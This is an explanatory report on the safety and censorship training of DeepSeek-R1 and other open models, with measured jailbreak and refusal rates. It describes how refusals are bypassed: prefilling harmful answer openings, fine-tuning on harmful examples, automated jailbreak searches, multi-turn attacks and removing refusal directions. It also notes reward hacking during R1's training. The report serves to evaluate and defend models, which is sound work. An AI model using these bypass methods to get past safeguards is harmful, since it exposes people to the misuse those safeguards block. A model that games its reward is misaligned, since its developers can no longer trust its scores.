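# How deep safety and censorship training goes in open reasoning models

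## How open reasoning models are trained to refuse, and what "depth" means

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights"), inspect them and change them. By September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of its training, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

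R1 often complies with requests for harmful help, yet it declines or reframes questions that the Chinese state treats as sensitive. Because its weights are open, outsiders can study both behaviours by recording what the model computes while it refuses, switching parts of it off, or retraining it to see which behaviours last. In much of this work, researchers are testing whether the training changed the model deeply or only superficially, leaving what it had learned before intact underneath. The answer affects how much protection a refusal offers once anyone can edit the model, and whether a company that removes the censorship ends up with a model that can answer the questions. Most of the research on the models' internals used small models trained to imitate R1, so it matters how DeepSeek made each of them.

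### Tokens, activations and refusals

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A refusal is an answer that openly declines the request. A model generates refusals the same way it generates any other text. Training has made the wording of a refusal more probable after certain kinds of prompts.

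A language model processes the prompt through a stack of layers to produce the next token. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Within the layers, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers who run the model themselves can read these activations, change them mid-run and see how the answer changes. They often find that a property of the prompt, such as whether the model is about to refuse it, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

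DeepSeek's own online service adds a filter to R1. According to the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the service checks each query against a list of keywords. It sends flagged conversations to another model, DeepSeek-V3, for review, and can then retract the answer. A person who downloads R1 gets the trained behaviour without this filter.

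### DeepSeek-R1's training stages

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens. All later training is post-training, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages of it.

The initial fine-tuning aimed to teach the model a readable style of reasoning, using a few thousand examples of long chains of thought. DeepSeek generated these with R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model, kept the solutions that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators polish them. Fine-tuning on an example means adjusting the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token yₜ given the prompt x and the tokens before it, which is done by minimising −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

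Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning came next. Here the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

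and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Fixed rules supplied the rewards: a maths answer had to match the reference, code had to pass its tests, and the chain of thought had to stay in one language. Nothing at this stage rewarded a refusal.

DeepSeek then used the resulting checkpoint, an intermediate version of the model, to generate data for a second round of fine-tuning. It sampled several answers per question and kept only the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model's own identity. DeepSeek took part of these from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-V3 supplied a chain of thought for some of them, but not for simple queries such as a greeting. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on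 this data, so the earlier reinforcement learning affected the final model only through the examples it had helped to produce.

The last stage, general reinforcement learning, is where safety gets a reward of its own. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under guidelines that the main text does not spell out. It used them to train a safety reward model, a second network that scores responses. The score covers the whole response, chain of thought included, whereas the reward for helpfulness looks only at the final answer. (The supplement gives a slightly different account, in which the harmlessness reward model learned from ranked responses.)

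DeepSeek used those 106,000 prompts to train the judge and drew R1's own harmlessness training from a separate pool of 12,000 questions. Only the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps used general prompts and preference-based rewards, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which the model learned to score higher with the reward model without giving better answers. DeepSeek kept most settings from the earlier reinforcement learning, which used 32 questions per step. If that number carried over, the 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions on all subjects, including mathematics, so R1 was probably never trained on many of the harmlessness questions.

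A brief training stage can still change a model considerably, and refusals may have entered earlier. DeepSeek-V3 had already gone through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the data R1 inherited from it could have included both refusals and approved political answers. DeepSeek's breakdown of the 804,745 fine-tuning samples has rows for mathematics, code, science, logic and "general" (177,812 samples), but none for safety or politics.

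### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs. They range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, small enough for a university laboratory to study their internals. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one from another company's open-weight model, using two to three passes over the same 800,000 or so samples, without reinforcement learning.

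| Distilled model | Starting model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

The intermediate checkpoint wrote the reasoning samples among the 800,000, and much of the rest came through DeepSeek-V3. All of them predate R1's final training stage, though people usually describe them as R1's outputs. The distilled models therefore never trained against the safety reward model or imitated a model that had. If one of them refuses a request, it either learned to do so from the general samples or inherited the behavior from its starting model. Meta had already trained the 70-billion-parameter model's starting point to follow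 instructions and decline some of them, so a refusal there may come as much from Meta's training as from DeepSeek's.

### What Chinese rules ask of political content

The published descriptions of R1's training stages don't mention political topics, but Chinese regulation makes it likely that these topics played a part somewhere in training. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". They forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Providers that discover illegal content must act on it, and the rules list retraining the model among the measures. Services able to shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The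 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that isn't offered to the public there.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which the AGORA archive holds in English, added more detailed requirements in February 2024. It requires providers to submit a safety assessment when they file. DeepSeek helped draft a national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard came too late to shape the original R1, but it shows what regulators look for. At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of the listed risks, and the standard counts what the model produces before any further processing, so adding a filter to the service would not be enough to pass.

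The standard also recommends two sets of at least 500 test questions each, one that a model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set covers China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs", so a model trained to refuse everything about Chinese politics would do badly on it. A developer can more easily satisfy both by training the model to refuse some questions and answer the others in the state's preferred framing, which this report calls narrative steering.

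### Five meanings of depth

Researchers who call safety training "shallow" may be measuring different things. For each meaning of the word, the table shows what one would have to observe to call a trained behaviour shallow or deep. The behaviour can be a refusal of a harmful request or a censored answer to a political question.

| What "depth" measures | Thin | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Training changed mainly the first few tokens; past those, the model continues much as it did before | Training still holds back the unwanted text far into the answer, and the model can break off midway |
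| Internal directions | Removing one direction from the activations ends the behaviour and leaves other abilities intact | The behaviour persists until researchers remove many independent directions |
| Layers and attention heads | Changing one layer or a handful of heads ends the behaviour | Many layers and heads contribute, and the rest make up for the few that researchers switch off |
| Further training | A few training steps, or training on harmless material, end the behaviour | The behaviour survives long training on examples that contradict it |
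| Knowledge | Accurate answers appear once the refusal is out of the way | The facts stay missing under every method, and the model learns them no faster than one that never had them |

The token sense comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which are ordinary chat models without a chain of thought. For each position k in a harmful answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of its base model, the version before such training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

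D(π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

The product formula shows why that is a weakness. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain to follow that token. The whole answer then has probability zero, but if someone else supplies the first token, the model will complete the answer. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening of a harmful answer and letting it continue. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer, rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with forty. They also started the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with a short refusal. Harmful answers fell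 from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

Their explanation is that ordinary training never covers what to do partway through a harmful answer. Human writers do not produce examples that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers the model has sampled, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever samples anything else. R1's final stage works the same way. When all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns almost nothing from that question. Even so, the result does not transfer directly to R1, because R1's first tokens are part of its chain of thought. For a reasoning model, "the first few tokens" can mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the final answer, and a study has to state which one it manipulated.

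Further training can also make refusals deeper in this sense. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful opening breaks off into a refusal, and the attack success rate with forty supplied tokens dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer method whose effect extends further into the answer, based on how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Averaged over three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, against 3.3 for a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. How many tokens deep a refusal goes therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, and a number from 2024 is no substitute for measuring the model at hand.

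A model can also apparently continue writing a harmful text while its activations contain clear evidence of the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the activations there. The further the response had gone, the easier it became to distinguish harmful from harmless texts using these activations. Activations at the ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal. A shallow refusal therefore need not mean that the model failed to detect the harm.

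Researchers can also measure depth inside the network by counting the directions that refusal depends on, or the layers and heads that produce it. The two counts can differ. If many heads in many layers all push activations along one direction, refusal would be shallow by the first count, because removing that direction would end it, but widely spread by the second. If a model still refuses after a head is switched off, other heads may have compensated, so the result does not prove that the head had no role. Both kinds of test also need a check on ordinary tasks, because an edit that wrecks the model will end its refusals too. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token, and the distilled models do not work this way, so a map of the heads that matter in a distilled model cannot simply be applied to R1.

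Further training can undo a model's refusals. In 2024 tests by Qi and colleagues, six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. After training on harmless summaries of everyday conversations, the same model complied with 23.4% of harmful requests. That harmless training raised Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, but harmful examples undid its refusals as thoroughly as Llama's. Penalizing changes to the opening tokens kept Llama's rate after harmful fine-tuning to 4.6%, which links this sense of depth, resistance to further training, to the first one. The link is loose, because the version of Llama that had learned to break off mid-answer was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. DeepSeek warns in *DeepSeek-R1* that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's safety protections.

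Whether knowledge is gone or only withheld is the hardest of these to test, and it matters most for censorship. A model that answers correctly after retraining may have picked up the answer from the retraining data, while a wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact. The second possibility is real for Chinese models, because the 2025 standard tells providers to filter all training data, including pre-training text, and to drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". DeepSeek describes the training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base as plain web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, so it is unclear how much politically sensitive material the data included. The cleanest comparison is therefore with the base model. If the base model can state a fact that the finished model will not, post-training caused the difference, and the remaining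 question is whether the finished model can still be made to state the fact.

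## How often DeepSeek-R1 complies with harmful requests

The simplest way to measure safety training is to send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies, which requires no access to the model's internals. Published rates for R1 range from 6% to 100%. Testers used different requests and different judges. Some asked directly, while others used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

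### Cisco's test of January 2025

The best-known figure for how often R1 complies with harmful requests is 100%, published by Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania at the end of January 2025. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours that include cybercrime, chemical weapons, misinformation and copyright violation. For each request, an automated algorithm searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, to make the results reproducible. Software detected refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks.

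The attack success rate was the share of the 50 behaviours for which the algorithm found a working jailbreak. It found one for all 50 against R1, and the assessment cost less than $50. OpenAI's o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the test, gave harmful answers 26% of the time (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other four models as Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rates between 36% and 96%.

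Fifty successes out of fifty do not prove that the attack always works. If it works on a share p of HarmBench's behaviours, the chance of 50 successes in 50 independent draws is p⁵⁰. A 95% confidence interval reaches down to the value of p at which that chance is 2.5%:

p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

DeepSeek-R1's true rate could therefore be as low as 93%. For o1-preview, 13 successes out of 50 give an interval of roughly 15% to 40%, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two reasoning models. The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is worse than the worst of the other models is much weaker, because that model's 96% is 48 out of 50, and a difference of two requests could easily arise by chance.

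That calculation covers only sampling error, for one attack. Cisco did not publish the algorithm with its results or report a rate for the same 50 requests without an attack. The 100% therefore measures how often a persistent search can make R1 comply, and is little evidence of how often R1 complies without one. News coverage blurred this difference. Dyos, for example, described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but Cisco used 50 harmful requests and ran a separate search for each.

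Cisco also sells AI security products, and its post on R1 recommends that companies buy third-party guardrails. That is a good reason to want tests from people who don't sell such products, though it doesn't make the count wrong. Cisco did not report whether it ran R1's weights itself or sent the requests to a hosted service, which might have had its own filter.

### What R1 does when asked directly

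R1 refuses many plain harmful requests. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 310 requests in the StrongReject benchmark and rated 84.7% of its responses safe. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 97.1%, a Gemini reasoning model 89.5% and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 76.4%, though outside filters may have helped Gemini and Kimi. The distilled models scored far lower than R1, from 19.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 55.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. This fits their training, which did not include R1's final stage with its safety reward.

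Repeating a request also raises the chance of getting at least one unsafe response. Jiang and colleagues sampled five R1 responses to each of 60 StrongReject requests, using the default settings of DeepSeek's service. Overall, 93.7% of the responses were safe, but all five were safe for only 78.3% of the requests.

R1 complies much more often on other question sets. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 on AIR-Bench, whose prompts cover rules from government regulations and company policies, and on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek published its own safety results in *DeepSeek-R1*. The table combines these results.

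| Requests, without a jailbreak | Number | Unsafe responses from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 310 | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek's in-house questions | 1,120 | 25.2% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 48.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 50.4% |
| HarmBench, as DeepSeek ran it | not given | 65.0% |
| Help with cyberattack techniques | 377 | 92.6% |
| Phishing a simulated victim over several turns | 200 | 100% |

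R1 refuses most reliably when questions are blunt and least reliably when technical tasks resemble ordinary security work. Most of the open models share this weakness. Zhou and colleagues rated 7.4% of R1's answers to the cyberattack requests safe, compared with 14.6% for DeepSeek-V3, 27.1% for Llama 3.3 and 80.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor HarmBench score to intellectual property, because R1 writes out song lyrics on request and the benchmark counts that as harm. Part of the score also comes from the chain of thought. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning from the judge, the unsafe share fell from 65% to 42%. Zhou and colleagues also found that R1's reasoning was less safe than its final answers on all four sets where they compared the two. In some cases R1 worked through harmful techniques before refusing, so anyone who can read the chain of thought still gets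 that material.

Measured compliance rates also depend on the judge, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little. Jiang and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels on 272 responses. The best, Llama Guard, matched the human labels 88.2% of the time, while a method that looks for standard refusal phrases matched them 70.2% of the time. DeepSeek found that HarmBench's usual judge, which is based on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, was unreliable, so it used GPT-4o instead.

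### What a jailbreak adds

DeepSeek provides the cleanest measure of the effect of jailbreaks, because it asked the same questions with and without them. For the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, it wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 across both languages. It then combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified the answers as safe, unsafe or rejected, and agreed with human raters on more than 95% of a sample of the questions asked without a jailbreak.

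| Model | Unsafe when asked directly | Unsafe with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the service's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the service's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 does only slightly worse than GPT-4o when asked directly, but far worse than the other models when jailbroken. The other companies' results include the effect of any filters those companies run, so the fairest comparison is between R1 and V3, both without filters. The gap between those two is almost 50 points.

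DeepSeek's filter brings R1's share of unsafe answers to jailbroken questions below o1's, but the filtered service also rejected 87.3% of those questions and 27.3% of the direct ones. Cisco's 100% figure probably describes the model without the filter, since Cisco could hardly have reached it through the filtered service if the filter works this well against other attacks. DeepSeek praises R1's handling of questions about illegal acts without clearly separating the model from the service. The filtered service gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, but the model alone did so for 28.9%, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

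DeepSeek's 85.9% figure for R1 is persuasive because the company had an incentive to report a better one. Other researchers reached the same broad view in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's language models as robust against direct harmful questions but vulnerable to jailbreaks, with R1 riskier than V3.

The order of the two DeepSeek models reverses with a different collection of jailbreaks, though. Zhou and colleagues used 810 prompts from WildGuard and measured an attack success rate of 73.9% for R1, 84.6% for V3, 82.1% for Llama 3.3 and 56.6% for o3-mini. (Another table in the paper implies 66.8% for R1, and the paper does not explain the difference.) R1 was the most resistant of the open models. Cisco partly funded this work and two of the researchers are at Cisco Research, so it isn't fully independent of the first test,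 but its result is more favorable to R1. Jiang and colleagues got a still more favorable result with 250 prompts from a related set, WildJailbreak. They judged 37.2% of R1's responses unsafe, fewer than for the Gemini model or Kimi k1.5.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) shows the same dependence on the attack used, across seven attacks on HarmBench requests. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo resisted most of the attacks better than DeepSeek's models did. But a version of Tree of Attacks with Pruning succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo and between 36.9% and 52.8% of the time against DeepSeek's models. This result is relevant to the first test because Cisco presented the algorithm it used there as an advance on its earlier work on Tree of Attacks with Pruning.

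By August 2026, *aiXamine* (2026) had scored R1 at 51.8 for resistance to jailbreaks, on a scale where 100 is best. That was weak by current standards, since Claude 4.5 scored 98.5, but close to the 51.4 scored by GPT-4o, one of the leading American models of R1's period.

### The US government's tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared R1, the updated R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It rated R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

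TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives compliance rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American models. It reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the DeepSeek results. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public, so their makers' filters may have blocked some requests. The American group also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so releasing the weights does not by itself explain the difference.

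CAISI is not neutral either. The announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But the gap is far too wide for tone to explain, and DeepSeek's own numbers point in the same direction.

### R1's successors and other Chinese models

DeepSeek's later models are much better at refusing direct requests. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (February 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 0.33% of plain requests and 9.6% of jailbroken ones. The rates were much higher for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for harder reasoning problems, at 11.67% and 45.33%.

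A model can have a low average compliance rate over a fixed set of jailbreaks and still fail completely against one of them. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the research organization FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The quickest took about 15 minutes of work and reused a published jailbreak for V3.2 without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

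Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API. Either the filter that protected R1 so well in DeepSeek's tests does not cover the API, or it failed. Complying with harmful requests has also become more dangerous since R1, because DeepSeek's newer models are more capable. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that V4-Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading American models.

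Refusals are also less reliable when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a new family of open models, includes 194 openly malicious agent tasks. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully refused 58.8% of them, Kimi K3 69.6% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 71.6%. The report's own model refused 58.2%.

GLM-5.2's protection against harmful requests is uneven. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 malicious cyber requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks, keeping the most effective one for each model. Even when jailbroken, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the answers it gave tended to contain less relevant detail than its ordinary ones. But when testers had it develop working software exploits as an agent, with no stated bad intent, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions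 more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's July 2026 model did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

In August the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) called the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", citing a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams. This description fits DeepSeek's models but not all other Chinese models. In *aiXamine*, R1 scored 51.8 for resistance to jailbreaks, while four of Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.6 and 99.2, above GPT-5 at 90.2 and slightly above Claude 4.5. After V4-Pro, it isn't safe to assume that the Qwen models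 would resist the next published jailbreak as well.

None of these tests change the model's weights. As CAISI points out, people who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals outright, so results from prompting are a lower bound on how easily they can misuse it.

### Closed models under repeated pressure

In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in *Proprietary Problems*. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the group, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

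| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A test using only single prompts would have missed most of Gemini 3 Pro's weakness. It would also have ranked Nova 2 Lite among the worst, even though that model was the most resistant in conversation. Conley and Chang selected prompts partly for being hard to resist, so the percentages apply to these attacks, not to everyday use.

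No DeepSeek model took part, so the study cannot show directly how R1 would compare. Its numbers are also on a different scale from those of the first Cisco test. In 2025 a request counted against the model if the algorithm found any jailbreak for it. In 2026 every attack counted separately, and the testers made about 4.8 of them per conversation. If each attack had an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of five would work is

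1 − (1 − p)⁵

On that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5's 11% becomes 45%, and GPT-5.4's 25% becomes 76%. Those figures are probably too high, because a model that resists one attack in a conversation is likely to resist the next. Still, some of the gap between R1's 100% and the low rates of today's closed models comes from how the testers counted.

Much of the gap is still real, since CAISI scored both groups by the same standard and found rates of 94% and 8%. But safety does not divide neatly between open and closed models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against two prominent closed models, and in *aiXamine* an open Qwen model with 4 billion parameters resisted jailbreaks far better than Gemini 3.

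### Did cheap training cause the weakness?

Cisco noted that R1 had reportedly cost about $6 million to train, and suggested that DeepSeek's economical methods, which it listed as reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's test could not isolate the effect of cost or of any one method, because the six models came from five companies and differed in size, data and safety training.

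Distillation is the easiest to set aside, because the smaller models were distilled from R1. It does seem to make those models less safe. Zhou and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B less safe than Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek built it from, on AIR-Bench and on all three cybersecurity sets. They describe the drop in safety as consistent across all their safety tests, but the distilled model did better on the WildGuard jailbreaks, at 74.6% against Llama 3.3's 82.1%.

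Reasoning alone does not convincingly explain R1's compliance either. The reasoning model o1 was the most resistant model in DeepSeek's comparison, and o1-preview was the most resistant in Cisco's. Conley and Chang found that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. A later section covers what goes wrong inside R1 between reading a request and answering it.

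R1's low training cost doesn't seem to explain its weakness to jailbreaks. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so they share the most expensive part of their training, but in *DeepSeek-R1* jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from V3 less than half as often as from R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. The WildGuard prompts produced the opposite ranking, which makes it hard to say how much R1's extra training hurt. Neither that result nor those for small models is evidence that the low budget was the cause. Qwen3.5-4B's near-perfect score suggests that a model doesn't have to be enormous to resist jailbreaks, although a small model can learn from the outputs of an expensive one, so its size is a poor guide to what its training cost.

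Too little safety training is a better explanation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's poor results unsurprising for this reason, and the published training recipe, which ends with 400 steps of mixed general training, is consistent with it. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two other reasoning models on safety examples that included a chain of thought. The models became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Fine-tuning R1 the same way and then repeating Cisco's attack would test the explanation directly.

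## What political censorship looks like in the models' answers

DeepSeek-R1 rarely gives a straight answer about Chinese politics. It may refuse, leave out facts that appeared in its reasoning, or answer in the Chinese government's preferred framing. The last is by far the most common, and a test that counts only refusals misses it.

### The service's filter and the model's own censorship

In January 2025, when people asked about Tiananmen Square on DeepSeek's website or app, R1 began writing an account of the 1989 massacre, then the text vanished and a stock message suggested talking about something else. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported the same for questions about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The service's filter, not the model, removed the answers.

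Meyer also ran the eight-billion-parameter distilled model on a laptop, where no filter applied. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs and gave information about Xi Jinping. It would not answer whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

DeepSeek's programming interface (API) has a filter too. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara sent the API 646 politically sensitive topics in February and March 2025. It rejected four with an error message and returned a blank reply to eight.

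Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, and report that the censorship persists when people download the model and run it themselves, without the filter. They started from the subjects of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, gathered related questions from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more. They then discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as harmful. Without this step, ordinary safety refusals could be mistaken for censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, for example, declined about 83% of an older collection of 1,156 prompts about Chinese politics, largely because the requests were unsafe in any country.

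Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, so their 10,030 prompts can't be used to estimate how often it does so. To measure that, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics, including all 30 questions on 66 of them. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

DeepSeek-V3, which supplied some of R1's training data, censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. This exaggerates the gap between the models, because the prompts were chosen for R1's censorship. But if R1 had simply inherited its political behavior from V3, the two should censor many more of the same prompts, so R1's own post-training probably made the censorship stronger.

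### How censorship reached a model built on Llama

Models distilled from R1 can show whether censorship spreads through training data. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from it.

They supplied the opening of each model's response so that it would list sensitive topics, rather than starting from a fixed list of questions, and used the topics it named to start further rounds. The model then wrote six requests about each topic, without a supplied opening, and they counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half the time. On Tulu-3-8B, an open model with public safety training data, this search found 83% of the topics that the data covers.

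Llama-3.3-70B answered requests about Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, protests, COVID-19, censorship and the Chinese political system, but the distilled model refused requests on all of these topics. Both models refused requests about common harms such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. When asked directly to list its forbidden topics, the distilled model named almost none of the Chinese ones, so a simple audit would have missed them.

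Llama had no such refusals, so the distilled model must have learned them from DeepSeek's training samples. Even a few political examples among those samples can be enough to teach this behavior. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a handful of censored answers about Taiwan. They tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

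| Censored examples added | Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, spread over different subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10, all ending in the same refusal | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

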